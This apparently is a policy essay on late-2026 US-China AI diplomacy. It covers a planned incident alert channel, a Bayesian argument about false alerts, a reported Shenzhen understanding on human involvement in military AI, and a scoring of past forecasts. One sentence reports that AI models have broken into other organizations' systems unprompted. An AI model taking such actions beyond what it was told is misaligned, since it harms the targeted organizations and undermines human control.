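Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text still used the term "AI". Though trivial, the discrepancy is a good reason to compare American descriptions of an understanding with what China publishes.

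China's Foreign Ministry also said that the two countries' armed forces would sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The memorandum could matter as much for AI as the dialogue does, because an accident with an autonomous weapon would first be a military crisis.

### The incident channel

Some people have compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The real hotline between Washington and Moscow was a teleprinter link that the two governments agreed to set up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Their memorandum specified the equipment at each end and the route of the cable.

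Nobody has published anything comparable for AI. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. In his speech on 10 November, Bessent did not say when the channel would start or how officials would handle alerts (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026). A week later, it was still unknown who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). As far as is publicly known, the channel was neither staffed nor in use by early December.

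A working channel between the two governments could be valuable, because models have already broken into other organizations' systems without anyone telling them to. If an American model did this to a Chinese power company, Beijing would have to decide whether it was an accident or an attack.

How much an alert would help depends on how often an attacker would send a false one. Say that Beijing initially thinks an attack and an accident are equally likely. It expects Washington to send an alert after 90% of accidents, and to claim falsely that there had been an accident after 30% of attacks. An alert then lowers the probability of an attack from 50% to

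$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 25\%.$$

If Beijing thinks Washington would lie after 90% of attacks, it learns nothing from the alert and the probability stays at 50%. This is a good reason to use a channel often for minor incidents, so that each side learns how honest the other is in its alerts. The channel also depends on companies to warn their governments, which can only pass on the warnings they receive.

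Bessent hoped the dialogue would do more than handle emergencies, and he expected the governments to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Both governments could exchange test methods with little sacrifice, but doing so would not oblige anyone to delay a model that failed a test.

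### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day new American restrictions on rented chips took effect. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne quotes him describing it in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
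- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These readings would have very different effects. If humans had to be involved in every military decision, a drone could not choose its own target and a missile defence system could not fire automatically. That would be stricter than a 2023 Pentagon directive, which called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The last reading would allow both, as long as a human had ordered the operation. Almost no government would want to launch a major operation without a human order, so the understanding would then have little effect.

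China has not clearly confirmed any of the three. The official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's view that the countries should work together against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control". It mentions neither an agreement on military decisions nor the incident channel. Xi's remark is compatible with Bessent's account, but it is only a general wish for human control, which is much less than a commitment about weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

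It is also unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place as planned. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but neither his reported remarks afterwards nor Xinhua's account describes a separate session.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne mentions tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce as topics for the meeting, but not AI. The decision on the truce may still affect the AI talks, because they began as part of the trade consultations.

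### Trump's reluctance and Xi's calls for control

In public, Xi sounds more worried about AI than Trump does. Trump agreed to the alert system in September but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control.

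The difference in policy is smaller. Trump's Treasury secretary proposed the alert system, and when the proposal became public, Beijing had not said whether it would accept. *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reported that both leaders had rebuffed calls from the American technology industry to slow down.

Xi's position also suits China's interests. New guardrails would probably constrain the leading American companies most, and the Chinese government, which censors its chatbots, has its own reasons to want AI under control. Xi may still be sincere, but he has not publicly offered to limit Chinese models in return for limits on American ones. Such an offer would be much better evidence of his intentions than a speech.

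### What the agreements restrain

| Date | Result | Kind | Confirmed by China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Statement | Yes, China endorsed it. |
| May 2024 | Geneva talks | Channel, which lapsed | Yes |
| November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Statement | Yes |
| May 2026 | Agreement to hold AI talks | Channel | Yes, the Commerce Ministry confirmed the first session. |
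| September 2026 | Regular dialogue and incident channel | Channel, with no sign yet that the incident line works | Yes |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | Statement, as described by Bessent | Only Xi's general call for human control |

None of these is a binding limit. The two statements about weapons cover how armed forces use AI, and they restrain each government only as far as it chooses to honour them. The embarrassment of breaking them gives them some force, but the other side would struggle to detect a violation before a war.

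None of the agreements limits how much compute a developer may use, which models it may train or when it may release them, so they do not slow AI development in either country. They might still make a race less dangerous if they prevent an accident from turning into a conflict. Supporters can also argue that modest agreements may lead to limits, since Washington and Moscow had a hotline nine years before they signed their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because the nuclear treaties covered weapons that each side could count from space.

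### Verdicts

| Forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Rivalry would rule out any agreement (the strongest pessimistic view). | Not borne out |
| A pause would simply benefit China (Schmidt, 2023). | Cannot be scored |
| A safety treaty between governments racing to superintelligence was "fanciful" (Aschenbrenner, 2024). | Not yet due |
| The world would eventually need an inspection agency for AI (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, 2023). | Cannot be scored |
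| The two countries would make a deal in 2028 or 2029 (*AI 2027*). | Not yet due |
| Biden and Xi would pledge to ban AI from autonomous weapons and nuclear control in November 2023 (South China Morning Post). | Not borne out |
| Narrow deals on nuclear command and incidents would come first (implied by Horowitz and Scharre, 2021). | Partly borne out |

The advocates of narrow deals made the most accurate predictions. As they expected, nuclear command and incidents were among the first subjects on which the two governments agreed, and there is still no broader treaty. They were only partly right, because Horowitz and Scharre had in mind rules of conduct for autonomous vehicles, but the governments have so far agreed only to tell each other when something goes wrong.

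The pessimists mainly doubted that the United States and China would agree to slow down, and the two countries have not done so. The pessimists were wrong, however, that the countries would agree on nothing. Aschenbrenner's forecast is about a later stage, when both governments believe superintelligence is close. A treaty with inspections of data centres would be strong evidence against his forecast, unlike another statement about human control.
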